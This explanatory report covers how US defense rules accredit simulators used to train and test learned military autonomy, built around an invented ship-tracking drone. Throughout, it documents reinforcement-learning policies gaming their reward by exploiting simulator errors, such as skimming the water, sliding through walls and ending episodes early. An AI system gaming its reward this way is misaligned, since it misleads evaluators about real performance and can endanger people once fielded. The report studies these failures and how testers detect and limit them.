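# Accrediting simulations used to train or test machine-learning military autonomy

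## What does it mean to accredit a simulator, and why does a learning system make it harder?

Accreditation is the official certification that a simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose. The US Department of Defense requires it before anyone in the department relies on a simulator's results. Here, a simulator means all the software, sometimes with real hardware attached, that stands in for the real world. It computes how a vehicle moves, what its sensors would register, and how the weather and the other ships, aircraft and people in the scene behave. The armed forces use simulators when live trials would be dangerous or too expensive, or when they don't have a real example of an enemy weapon. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) warns that a simulation can only approximate the actual system, however much a program spends on it.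 The department therefore uses a procedure called verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) to judge when the approximation is good enough to act on.

Machine learning lets developers use a simulator to produce a system (training use) as well as to produce evidence about a finished one (evaluation use). In training use, a learning algorithm runs through many simulated missions, and the scores from those missions shape the behavior of the fielded system.

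In an invented but ordinary program, a small uncrewed aircraft has to find a ship at sea with an infrared camera and then follow it. The aircraft uses two learned parts. A detector marks where a ship appears in each camera frame. A flight policy, a learned rule that maps observations to actions, takes the detector's output and the aircraft's speed, height and heading, and issues steering and throttle commands. The developer trains both parts in a simulator. The program then evaluates the aircraft in thousands of simulated flights and in 30 live flights over water.

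Testers want the simulator's results because there are so few live flights. Even if the aircraft succeeds in all 30, and the flights are independent and represent the conditions that matter, the usual 95 percent lower confidence limit on its true success rate is about 90 percent. Thirty flights also cover only a few combinations of sea state, time of day, range and ship type, while a simulator can run a great many overnight.

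### What an accreditation certifies

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), better known as DoD Instruction 5000.61, provides the basic definitions. It took effect in September 2024 and was still unchanged in September 2026, according to *DoW Issuances*, the official list of such instructions from the Department of War, as the department is now called.

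Verification means determining that a simulator accurately represents its developer's conceptual description and specifications. If the specification for the ship-following simulator gives a formula for noise in the infrared camera, verification checks that the code computes that formula. Validation means determining how accurately the simulator represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". In this example, it checks how closely the formula matches the noise in real cameras. Validation compares the simulator with a referent, the department's term for a codified body of knowledge about the thing being simulated. For the camera, the referent might be laboratory measurements, frames from earlier flights, or the established physics of heat radiation.

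Accreditation is the decision to approve a simulator for a specific use. The accreditation authority, the organization or individual responsible for that decision, judges the evidence against accreditation criteria for that use. A simulator can pass verification but fail validation if its code correctly implements a wrong formula. It can also pass both with a known, modest error and still be denied accreditation because the intended use requires greater accuracy.

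Accreditation depends on the specific intended use, which in the instruction is a detailed written statement. It must cover the class of problems the user wants to address, how the user will apply the simulator, and the kind of outputs it will produce. For the ship-following aircraft, the problem might be to estimate, for a fielding decision, the probability that a given software version finds a frigate-sized ship and keeps it in view for 20 minutes, at night, in waves of up to two meters. The user would run the actual flight software through several thousand randomly varied flights, and the output would be a success rate with a confidence interval.

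A general accreditation would make little sense under these definitions, because they tie validation to a particular use. A simulator with a flat, featureless sea may predict the aircraft's fuel consumption very well but would be worthless for estimating how often the detector mistakes a warm patch of water for a hull.

The restriction also applies within a single use. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), DoD Manual 5000.102, covers simulators in operational tests, the realistic trials that inform decisions about buying and fielding a system. The operational test agency, the military service's independent tester, may not accredit a simulator until verification and validation are complete for the intended evaluation in the intended region of the operational envelope, the range of conditions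 in which the system should work. The agency therefore can't use evidence from calm seas in daylight to accredit a simulator for rough seas at night.

One partial exception is that the Army allows an official to accredit a simulator for a generic set of applications. But according to the Department of Defense's simulation guidebook, a program that uses such a simulator for test and evaluation still needs an accreditation for its own specific use. Earlier work makes this easier, since the new team can usually concentrate on what has changed.

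The process uses four documents, whose templates are in the Department of Defense's *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulations* (MIL-STD-3022, 2008).

- The Accreditation Plan sets out the criteria, the method for assessing the simulator against them, and the resources the assessment needs.
- The V&V Plan lists the verification and validation tasks that will produce the necessary information.
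- The V&V Report gives the results of those tasks, along with the simulator's assumptions, capabilities, limitations and risks, and any unresolved issues.
- The Accreditation Report records the assessment and the decision.

Different groups usually write the four documents at different times, and much of the content is common to all of them. Under Instruction 5000.61, the record must also identify the exact version of the simulator and its associated data, so the certificate applies to one build of the software.

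The order of the work also matters, because setting the acceptability criteria early keeps a team from later choosing a standard that its simulator happens to meet. The simulation guidebook includes a nine-step sequence from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the department. The team starts with the intended use statement. It then picks the response variables (for the aircraft, perhaps the share of each flight with the ship in frame) and the factors likely to affect them, such as wave height, range and sun angle. Next, it sets the acceptability criteria and estimates how much data it will need to judge them. Only then does the team run repeated rounds of simulation, live test and correction. Finally, it verifies the final version, compares that version statistically with real-world data, and judges whether the simulator is acceptable.

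### The parts of an autonomy simulator

A simulator for an autonomous vehicle is an assembly of models, and each can be wrong in its own way. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) separates models of the host platform, including its sensors, from models of the environment. For the ship-following aircraft the main parts are these:

- Vehicle dynamics: equations that turn a steering or throttle command into motion, given the aircraft's mass, lift, drag and engine response.
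- Sensor models: here mainly the infrared camera. The software has to work out how much heat radiation reaches the lens from hull, funnel, sea and sky, and then add the blur, noise and dead pixels of a real instrument.
- Terrain and weather: coastline, waves, wind, haze, cloud and time of day. Several of these feed the sensor model as well as the dynamics.
- Other actors: the target ship, which may turn or speed up, and any fishing boats or aircraft nearby.
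- Interfaces to the autonomy software: the connections through which simulated camera frames and instrument readings reach the real detector and policy, and through which their commands come back.

Different organizations are responsible for these parts. Under Instruction 5000.61, the Defense Intelligence Agency is the final validation authority for representations of foreign forces, such as a simulated foreign warship. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency leads on terrain, and each military department is responsible for representations of its own forces.

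The parts run in a loop. The policy issues a command, the dynamics model moves the aircraft, the camera model renders the view from the new position, the detector processes that frame, and the policy issues its next command. A small error in one part can therefore spread to the others. If the simulated aircraft turns slightly too sharply, the next frame comes from the wrong angle, the detector's output shifts, and the policy responds to a situation that would not have arisen over real water.

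In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends running the real system's exact software inside the simulator where practical. This removes one source of doubt but creates some engineering problems. Simulation platforms such as Unity and Unreal Engine, both originally built for video games, handle rotations differently, which makes it harder to connect systems. Some autonomy software works properly only in real time, so running the simulation faster makes it less realistic. More detailed physics also takes more computing time, so a program has to choose how much detail it needs to answer its questions. Whatever it chooses, there will probably still be some difference between performance in the simulator and performance in the world, which engineers call the reality gap.

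### How the detector and the flight policy learn

The word "model" has two meanings in this field, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) cautions against confusing them. In modeling and simulation, a model is a representation of something real. In machine learning, it is a procedure that a computer has derived from many examples, with corrective feedback for wrong outputs. Computer vision models may have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation.

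The ship detector is a perception model, which turns sensor data into detections, classes or tracks. It is trained by supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers. Each example is an infrared frame with a label, either a box around the ship or a note that the frame contains no ship. The detector's parameters start out more or less arbitrary. During training, the detector predicts a box, a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the label, and the training algorithm adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. After many passes through the examples, the developer measures missed ships and false alarms on frames not used in training. A person has to draw the boxes on real frames, but a simulator can label its frames automatically because it placed the ship in the scene.

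Nobody could write labels of that kind for the flight policy, because no single steering command is correct on its own. A turn that loses track of the ship for two seconds may put the aircraft in a much better position a minute later. Reinforcement learning is the usual method for learning such sequences of choices.

The state is the full description of the simulated world at one instant: where the aircraft and the ship are, how fast they move, the waves, the wind, the remaining fuel. The policy receives only part of this, in this case the detector's box and the aircraft's instrument readings, and returns an action. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, a number from a formula that the developer wrote. The formula might give 1 point for every second with the ship in frame, subtract a little for each violent turn, and subtract 100 for hitting the water. An episode is one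 complete run, from launch until the time limit or a crash. Training tries to make the average total reward per episode as large as possible:

J(π) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards a little less weight. At first the actions are close to random. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, identifies which actions led to higher total rewards than usual, and changes the policy's parameters to make those actions more likely in similar situations. It repeats this, possibly for millions of episodes. A million 20-minute episodes would take 38 years to run one after another in real time, so developers run many copies of the simulator in parallel, faster than real time, and often accept coarser physics to gain speed.

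Those episodes all run in the simulator, not over real water, so training raises J as the simulator computes it. Every reward in that J comes from the simulator's equations, including the ones that are wrong.

### Why prior training in the simulator matters

Validation compares a simulator with live data, meaning measurements from real tests, exercises or operations. The Department of Defense's operational-test manual requires live data from the test range to be directly comparable to the runs for record, the simulation runs whose results formally count in the evaluation. Testers who extend that comparison to further runs are assuming, though the manual does not state it, that the tested system has not adapted to the simulator. If a missile's designers worked from wind-tunnel data, the simulator's errors affect its results only by chance. Some errors make the missile look better than it is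 and others make it look worse, and a tester who knows their typical size can allow for them.

A policy that has trained in the simulator is in a different position. Training kept whatever raised the simulated score, and a simulator artifact, a regularity with no counterpart in the real world, can raise the score just as good flying can. (Reliance on one to score well is artifact exploitation.)

Choosing a policy by its simulated score tends to favor policies that the simulator overrates. Let a policy's overrating be its score in the simulator minus its score in reality. Let S be the policy that scores best in the simulator and R the one that would score best in reality. S scores at least as high as R in the simulator and no higher than R in reality, so the simulator overrates S at least as much as it overrates R. The difference may be small. It would be zero with an accurate simulator, and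 real training only approximates the best simulated score. Still, the error has a direction, and averaging over more simulated flights will not remove it.

An example with invented figures shows how this affects validation. Suppose testers check the simulator with a conventional hand-written autopilot, which follows the ship successfully in 80 percent of live flights and 79 percent of simulated ones. Training in the same simulator then produces a policy that succeeds in 91 percent of simulated flights but only 62 percent of live ones. The validation data were sound, but they measured the simulator's accuracy along the paths the autopilot flew, and the learned policy flies different paths.

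The assumption of an unadapted system seems never to have been strictly true, since engineers have tuned autopilots in simulators for decades. The argument above applies to a person who picks designs by simulated score as much as to an algorithm, but the difference in degree is large. An engineer adjusts a limited number of settings, mostly with a physical reason for each that colleagues can review. Reinforcement learning may adjust many thousands of parameters over millions of episodes and leaves no such reasons behind. Learning causes this difficulty only when it adapts the system to the simulator. A detector that learned only from real infrared frames has not adapted to the simulator at all, and might even perform worse there than at sea.

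The department's manual bars validating a simulator with data used to create, fit or train it, because agreement with those data would prove little. Testing a policy in the simulator used to train it has the same weakness, but the manual has no equivalent rule for this.

The ship-following program therefore has to use its 30 live flights, the only evidence free of the simulator's errors, both to measure how well the aircraft performs and as a referent for the simulator. If the developer uses 12 of them to correct the simulated sea, 18 remain for validation. If the developer then retrains the policy in the corrected simulator, as is very likely, all 30 flights will have been flown with a policy that the program no longer plans to field.

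## How do learning systems exploit errors in a simulator?

Robotics researchers have documented for years that learned policies exploit simulator errors. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, warns that a policy can perform very well in simulation simply by exploiting modeling inaccuracies and corner cases, and that moving such a policy to a real robot can endanger people nearby.

### How training finds an error

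Suppose the simulator for the ship-following aircraft has a bug. Below a height of 5 meters, its camera model leaves out the glare from the waves, so the ship's hull stands out perfectly. A conventional autopilot cruises at 60 meters and never meets the bug. A policy in training could come to depend on it as follows:

1. Early actions are nearly random, and once in a while they take the aircraft below 5 meters without a crash.
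2. In those episodes the detector holds the ship for longer, so the total reward is higher than usual.
3. The algorithm makes the actions that led there slightly more likely.
4. More episodes now reach low altitude, which gives the policy more practice at skimming the water, so it crashes less and scores higher still.
5. Eventually most of the training experience comes from the region where the simulator is wrong, and the policy gets little practice anywhere else.

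The process compounds, so a very rare error can come to dominate the result. Suppose one early flight in 10,000 gets below 5 meters and survives, and each update of the policy raises the odds of this by 10 percent. A tester who sampled 1,000 early flights would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing the bug. After 97 updates, half of all flights would exploit it. Real training is much less regular and may well miss an error altogether, but random testing before training still reveals little about which errors will matter afterward.

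A learning system exploits a simulator error only if its available actions can reach the error and doing so raises the reward. When an error lowers the reward, training steers the policy away from it, and the policy may then fail to learn something that is possible in reality. For instance, if the simulated gusts behind a ship were too violent, the policy might never learn to fly there, although a real aircraft could.

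### Other failures that look similar

A policy can do well in simulation and badly at sea without having exploited an artifact. Engineers often confuse four kinds of failure, which have different remedies.

| Failure | What it might look like in the ship-following program | Would an accurate simulator prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact exploitation | The policy skims the water because the camera model omits glare there | Yes |
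| Badly specified reward | The policy keeps the ship as a distant speck, because the formula pays for seconds in frame and ignores whether the view is any use | No |
| Overfitting to a few scenarios | The policy has in effect memorized the 20 ship tracks used in training | No, it needs more tracks |
| Perception shortcut from rendering | The detector responds to a crisp outline that the renderer draws around every hull | Yes, if the images are accurate too |

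The perception shortcut is the failure most similar to artifact exploitation, since both depend on something that exists only in the simulator. A detector has no influence over which training frames it receives, so it learns a shortcut only if the shortcut is common in those frames, and an engineer can look for it in the dataset before training starts. A policy's actions, however, determine which states it encounters next, so it can end up in states that were almost absent from the simulator's output when anyone last checked it.

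### Older cases

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) gives two early examples of behavior that did well only in simulation. In one, simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve walking instead grew tall and fell over. In the other, agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game "surfed" on top of obstacles by exploiting a quirk of the physics engine. The surfing is artifact exploitation, but the falling probably came from a badly specified reward, because tall bodies fall over in the real world too.

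Kadian and colleagues measured a case of this in Habitat, a simulator they used to study robots that have to drive to a given point indoors. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the wall, as characters do in many video games. A real robot's bump sensors would make it stop. The trained agents used the sliding to cut corners, and because the simulator measured each step as a straight line, some of their recorded paths went through walls and appeared "better than optimal".

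To find out how much this mattered, the team built three obstacle courses in a laboratory, scanned them in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. They ran nine navigation policies over the same routes in both places, 405 runs on the real robot and 405 in simulation. The real runs took 40.5 hours. For each policy i they then had a simulated score sᵢ and a real score rᵢ, and they calculated the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two, which they call the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient:

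SRCC = covariance(s, r) / (standard deviation of s × standard deviation of r)

A coefficient of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. Under the settings of a 2019 public competition, the coefficient for success rate was 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. Disabling sliding raised the coefficient to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, the coefficient rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of policy pairs that the simulator ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

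The new figures are probably slightly too favorable, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 simulator settings using the same nine policies and real runs, without a separate set to confirm the choice. The competition settings and the best settings differ only in the sliding, though, so the comparison does isolate its effect.

They also write that policies which rely on sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their results for individual policies are milder. Three of the nine policies had trained with sliding on. On the path-length score, which runs from 0 to 1, scores under the competition settings were too high by an average of 0.16 for those three and 0.08 for the other six. On the real robot, the three averaged 0.61 and the six averaged 0.55. The two groups also trained with different amounts of noise in their movements, so this doesn't show that sliding helped.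 Sliding clearly made the simulator's scores unreliable evidence of real-world performance, but it is less clear how much it harmed the policies.

The best-known military example is the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had eight teams develop agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights. In the final that August, the winning agent, from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. DeMay, White and colleagues built the simulation at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, their 2022 paper, attributes the result to very accurate forward gun attacks that produced quick kills when the aircraft first met. They concede that the agents had "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information".

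Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, describes three simplifications in the simulation. The agent received exact data on both aircraft, whereas a real fighter has to estimate its opponent's position and speed from imperfect sensors. The simulation had no real gun model, and an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a one-degree cone 3,000 feet long, so the agent never had to learn when to pull the trigger. The simulation also didn't enforce the 500-foot separation that pilots must keep in training, and both aircraft routinely flew closer than that.

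Heron's tactic of aiming very precisely at an oncoming aircraft would have benefited from all of this, but only a rematch with noisy data and a realistic gun could show how much the 5–0 result depended on it. The bubble is a safety rule that wouldn't apply in real combat, so its absence is a different problem from the perfect data.

The approach later worked in the air. DARPA put AI agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot on board, and reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results" (DARPA, 2023). According to Edwards Air Force Base, the teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, though these changes may not all have corrected simulator errors. The X-62A then flew real dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it.

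Learning systems also exploit errors in simulators that contain no flight physics. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes training "artificial commanders" for a brigade-sized attack, using an adapted version of the video game StarCraft II and a military planning simulator called OpSim. In early experiments, an agent sent armored vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. An agent could benefit from doing this in the StarCraft version, where the main terrain feature was a dry riverbed with few crossing points and the reward formula gave 10 points for getting across.

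Goecks and colleagues found that such exploits often go unnoticed until someone carefully inspects the trained agent's behavior. They also noted that a learning agent can help developers find a simulator's defects. They were concerned, too, that learned policies would sacrifice units whenever doing so raised the final score. That problem comes from the reward formula, so repairing the terrain would not fix it.

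### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Better simulators have not eliminated the problem. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports that in early experiments with a four-legged robot, policies earned high rewards by jittering the robot's feet very rapidly, which the real robot could not reproduce. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) traces a similar case, in a robotic fish, to a particular equation. The fish's simulator calculates the force of the water from the tail's motion at that instant, without accounting for how the water was already moving. It therefore does not distinguish a large slow stroke from a small fast flutter. Training settled on the flutter, which the fish's motor didn't reproduce. Nobody had fitted the water model's coefficients for that motion either.

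A more extreme result comes from a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen after each action and serves as the simulator. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published world model of a four-legged robot, trained walking policies inside it, and then ran them in a conventional physics simulator. The policies fell in all 80 test episodes, although at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes inside the world models had ended in a fall. The recordings used to build the models contained 10,000 moments of walking and no falls, so the models had no examples of failure to learn from. The failed policies' simulated states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy that walks. Singh worked alone, built the physics simulator by hand and used no real robot, so the audit compares one simulator with another.

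The same audit describes a badly specified reward in a different world model. The reward formula subtracted a penalty whenever the model's predictions were uncertain. This penalty outweighed any reward the policy could get by walking, so training produced a policy that ended each episode immediately, shortening episodes from 228 steps to 1.

Flight results are more encouraging. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small aircraft whose learned controller intercepted a virtual target in real flight, behaving much as it had in simulation. Approaches from behind the target had the highest success rate in simulation, but the direction of approach did not necessarily make a difference in real flight. Simulated engagements also ended when the aircraft reached the target, whereas in real flight the aircraft continued past it and, in several engagements,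 turned back aggressively to find it again. A more accurate aerodynamic model would not have prevented this, because the simulated scenarios did not include what happened after the aircraft reached the target.

### How testers can detect exploitation

One common check is to run the finished policy, unchanged, in a second simulator with different physics software. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to policies that make a humanoid robot imitate 14 recorded human motions. Policies trained in the Isaac Sim simulator succeeded 95.7 percent of the time there, but only 14.3 percent of the time in Isaac Gym, which comes from the same company, and 3.6 percent in MuJoCo, another widely used simulator. Such drops are not inevitable, since *GLoRI* (2026) reports a humanoid policy that, when moved from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo, still completed 97 percent of the motions it had trained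 on and 94 percent of new ones.

Moving a policy to a second simulator can't settle whether it exploited an error in the first. *GBC* (2025) treats a successful move to MuJoCo as confirmation that its policy had not overfitted to the original simulator, but this goes too far because two simulators can share an error. That seems quite likely in defense work if both take their models of the sea or of enemy aircraft from the same source. A drop in performance is also ambiguous. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein and Masetty, 2026) points out that parameters fitted for one simulator may not carry over to another, so the second simulator may be a worse match for the real robot. A policy can also fail under any small change without having gained anything from an error.

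When testers suspect a particular artifact, they can remove it and score the same policy again, alongside a comparison group that trained without the artifact. In a larger set of scanned buildings, the average score of Kadian and colleagues' three policies trained with sliding fell from 0.61 to 0.34 once sliding was off. The average for the six trained without it also fell, from 0.63 to 0.46, because hitting a wall now stopped them too, so only the first group's extra loss suggests reliance on sliding. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* describes a similar approach in real flight. After early failures that could have come from either the controller or the camera system, the team replaced the camera's detections with a virtual target, and the controller then worked.

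Testers can remove an artifact only if someone has thought of it. Unusually high scores can be the first hint, and the clearest are those that beat a physical limit, like Habitat's better-than-optimal paths. For the ship-following aircraft, testers could calculate the tightest turn its wings can support, or the greatest range at which its camera could resolve a hull, and pull out every simulated flight that did better. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends automated searches for outliers and for regions where a model's output changes rapidly, partly to choose where to test live. It presents these searches mainly as a way to find unsafe conditions, but they would also pick out suspiciously good flights.

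Strange behavior in simulation is weak evidence that a controller is exploiting a simulator error. The interceptor's controller swung its rudder heavily back and forth in simulation, much like the robot's jittering feet, but it did the same in real flight and still reached the virtual target. For the robotic fish, the stronger evidence was a plot of commanded against measured motor angle, which showed that the motor wasn't following its commands.

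Programs with several policies and enough live data can also repeat Kadian and colleagues' correlation test. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results for robots picking up objects, using 752 real trials, so a modern simulator can rank policies very well on a narrow task. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) discusses newer measures, including one that penalizes a wrong ranking more when the two policies differ more in real performance.

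These measures suit a researcher who wants to pick the better of two policies. Accreditation often requires more, because the intended use may be to estimate a success rate. A simulator that overestimated every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points would still show a perfect correlation between simulated and real results. A high correlation among existing policies is also limited evidence that the simulator will be accurate for a new policy, which may have trained for longer and learned to exploit an error that the others did not.

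### How far randomization prevents it

The usual defense is domain randomization, which means changing the simulator's parameters from episode to episode during training. Instead of maximizing the score J in one simulated world, training maximizes the average over many:

J_random(π) = average over ξ of J(π, ξ)

ξ stands for one random draw of the parameters, such as wind, drag and camera noise. A trick that works only at one exact value of drag will fail in most draws and so earn little reward. In a typical example for a drone, *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) randomizes the drag coefficients, varies the response to each control command by up to 20 percent either way, and models delays.

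The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends automatic domain randomization, in which software generates the variations, for testing as well as training. It advises varying both the environment (lighting, weather, terrain) and the system itself (sensor noise, actuator limits), and says small variations should reduce overtraining. It lists three drawbacks, which are the computing power required, the risk of unintended bias in the variations, and the need for experts to set realistic ranges. Kadian and colleagues' results support the point about realistic ranges. They added noise to the simulated robot's movements, using a model based on measurements of real robots, and the simulator predicted reality best with that noise set to zero.

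The guidebook's list omits a more basic limit of randomization, which changes the numbers in a simulator's equations but not the equations themselves. No choice of wall friction would have removed Habitat's sliding rule, and no choice of coefficients makes the robotic fish's simulated water retain the effects of earlier motion. If a program trains and tests a policy in the same randomized simulator, an exploit that relies on an error in the equations will work in every variation.

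Lei and colleagues tested this limit on one of their 14 motions. Policies trained with randomized parameters in a single simulator succeeded in 10 percent of attempts in MuJoCo. Training in two simulators at once gave the same 10 percent, and training in three gave 100 percent. Over all 14 motions, the three-simulator policies succeeded in about 56 percent of attempts in MuJoCo, better than any single-simulator policy but far from reliable. Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that mixing simulators narrows the reality gap, but it assumes that the real world is closer to some blend of the simulators than to any one of them. A program would need live data to show that this is true of its own simulators.

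Developers can also limit what the policy can do. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* recommends letting the policy adjust only a few parameters of a swimming motion, so that the physics has to be right only for the movements those parameters can produce. For the ship-following aircraft, that could mean a minimum height and a cap on how fast steering commands may change, enforced by ordinary code in both the simulator and the real aircraft. The minimum height would keep the policy from exploiting the glare bug even if nobody knew the bug existed, but it would also rule out any real advantage of flying low.

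## What do US defense rules of 2023 to 2026 require, and what do they leave out?

US defense rules require testers to accredit any simulator whose results replace required live data in an operational test. The procedure is the same whether or not the system under test learned its behavior in that simulator. The rules are directives, instructions and manuals, which bind every part of the Department of Defense. Guidebooks are only advice, and contractors must follow any of these documents only as far as their contracts require.

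### The documents in order

In January 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed *DoD Directive 3000.09*, which replaced a 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The new directive, from the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, aims to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as attacks on the wrong target. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in an online collection of AI laws and rules, the directive includes testing requirements and requires that humans be able to intervene when a weapon begins to operate in unintended ways. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite added a flowchart of approval decisions and a working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The directive concerns weapons, so it would cover the ship-following aircraft only if the aircraft were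 armed or part of a weapon system.

Programs can also draw on nonbinding advice. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a report in 2023 on how the Air Force tests AI. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose duties include issuing guidance and best practices for testing AI, published testing frameworks in 2024. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on the subject in March 2025.

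The general rule for simulators is Instruction 5000.61. The Department of Defense's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering issued it in September 2024 to replace a 2009 version. It binds the whole department and covers simulators that others develop or use on the department's behalf. It leaves a lot to judgment because the effort should be "flexible, tailorable, and adaptable" and in proportion to the risk of relying on the simulator. It includes uncertainty quantification, an estimate of how far a simulator's results may be off, only as a supplementary method. The instruction does not mention AI or machine learning.

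On December 9, 2024, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, issued stricter rules for its field. The main one, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), requires statistical uncertainty quantification as part of accreditation. DOT&E issued several manuals with it, including *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and *DoD Manual 5000.102*, which covers the accreditation of simulators and replaced three DOT&E memoranda from 2002, 2016 and 2017. Manual 5000.102 still cites the 2009 version of Instruction 5000.61, which the Department of Defense had replaced 12 weeks earlier, but this probably makes no practical difference.

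The three 2025 guidebooks cover AI-enabled systems, autonomous systems, and simulation for testing. The Department of Defense published the guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February, and its foreword describes it as "a valuable resource". The AI and autonomy guidebooks deal with developmental testing, the engineering trials a program runs while still building the system.

The rules on AI and the rules on simulators meet in one short section of Manual 5000.101. If testers need a simulator to complement live data on an AI-enabled system, they must follow Instruction 5000.61 and Manual 5000.102. The ship-following program would come under the rules as follows:

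| Part of the program | Instruction 5000.61 | Manual 5000.102 | Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator that produces runs for record | Applies | Applies | Sends testers to the other two |
| Simulator used only for training | Applies | Probably does not apply | Adds nothing |
| Ship detector (supervised learning) | Not a simulator | Not a simulator | Applies |
| Flight policy (reinforcement learning) | Not a simulator | Not a simulator | Excluded |

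### What the accreditation procedure requires

Under Manual 5000.102, the operational test agency first writes acceptability criteria, including how much uncertainty in the results it will accept. The person who manages the simulator then writes a verification and validation plan. The plan names the response variables, the conditions the team will vary, and any fixed or missing conditions that could significantly influence the results. It must also describe how much of the operational envelope the live data will cover.

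The plan has to justify the amount of live data, normally with a power analysis, which calculates how many trials a team needs for a good chance of detecting an error of a given size. Suppose, with invented figures, that the simulator predicts a 90 percent success rate for the ship-following aircraft, but the true rate is 75 percent. The program has 18 live flights left for validation, after using 12 to correct the simulated sea. If the testers reject the prediction when five or more of the 18 flights fail, they would reject a correct prediction only about 3 percent of the time, but they would catch the 15-point error only 48 percent of the time. If they could use all 30 flights for validation and rejected the prediction at seven or more failures, they would catch the error 65 percent of the time. A program that did this calculation early would learn that it needed more flights, or that it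 could reliably detect only larger errors.

The manual also requires numerical estimates of two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random variation and shrinks as the number of runs grows. If a policy succeeds in 91 percent of 10,000 simulated flights, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points either way. Systematic uncertainty comes from "unknown but constant errors" in a measurement or simulator, and more runs don't reduce it. A team must estimate both even when it has no live data for comparison, though the manual accepts rough estimates in that case.

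Testers should collect live data in a way that minimizes extrapolation. For parts of the envelope without live data, the manual suggests methods such as sensitivity analysis, expert review and comparison with a more detailed simulator. A team may also validate the simulator piece by piece, for example by checking the camera model in a laboratory and the flight dynamics in early flights, but it must also validate the connections between the pieces. Physical laws can sometimes support extrapolation. In other cases, a lack of live data may prevent accreditation for that part of the envelope.

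These alternatives suit a missile better than a learned policy. An expert may understand the physics of a missile's flight at speeds well outside the tested range, but has much less basis for predicting what a neural network will do in untested conditions. A more detailed simulator may also share the simpler one's errors.

DOT&E has additional powers over programs on its published oversight list. The operational test agency must accredit the simulator before the runs for record unless DOT&E grants a waiver. DOT&E also reviews the verification and validation plan, which it must receive at least 30 days before the test, accreditation or runs for record. It analyzes the results independently.

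### Where the rules stop

The most direct gap is that Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning as "the most mature area" and does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". Reinforcement learning is the kind that depends most on simulators. A team could train the ship detector entirely on real infrared frames, but it could hardly fly millions of real episodes to train the flight policy. DOT&E intends to update the manual when test procedures for the excluded types mature. There is a reasonable argument for waiting, since a premature manual could force every program to run tests that don't work.

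The simulator still needs accreditation despite the exclusion, because Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.102 contain no similar exclusion. But the AI-specific requirements don't apply to the program. For a supervised model, these requirements oblige the program manager to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The test plan must explain when, how and how often the model is trained, and testers must account for the possibility that training twice on the same inputs will produce different models. Testers would want at least as much information about a reinforcement-learning policy. They would need the reward formula, the exact version of the training simulator, and the ranges over which the developer randomized the simulator's parameters.

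Some of this survives in Instruction 5000.98, which requires a program's test team to advise the manager on the access testers need to algorithms, data and models. But the team's duty is only to advise, and the instruction gives much less detail than the manual. It is also unclear how the exclusion applies to a system that combines both kinds of learning. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to consider each model in a system as well as the models' combined results. For the ship-following aircraft, the combined result depends on the excluded policy as much as on the detector. A cautious test agency would probably apply the manual to the whole aircraft, but a program office short of time could argue that this isn't required.

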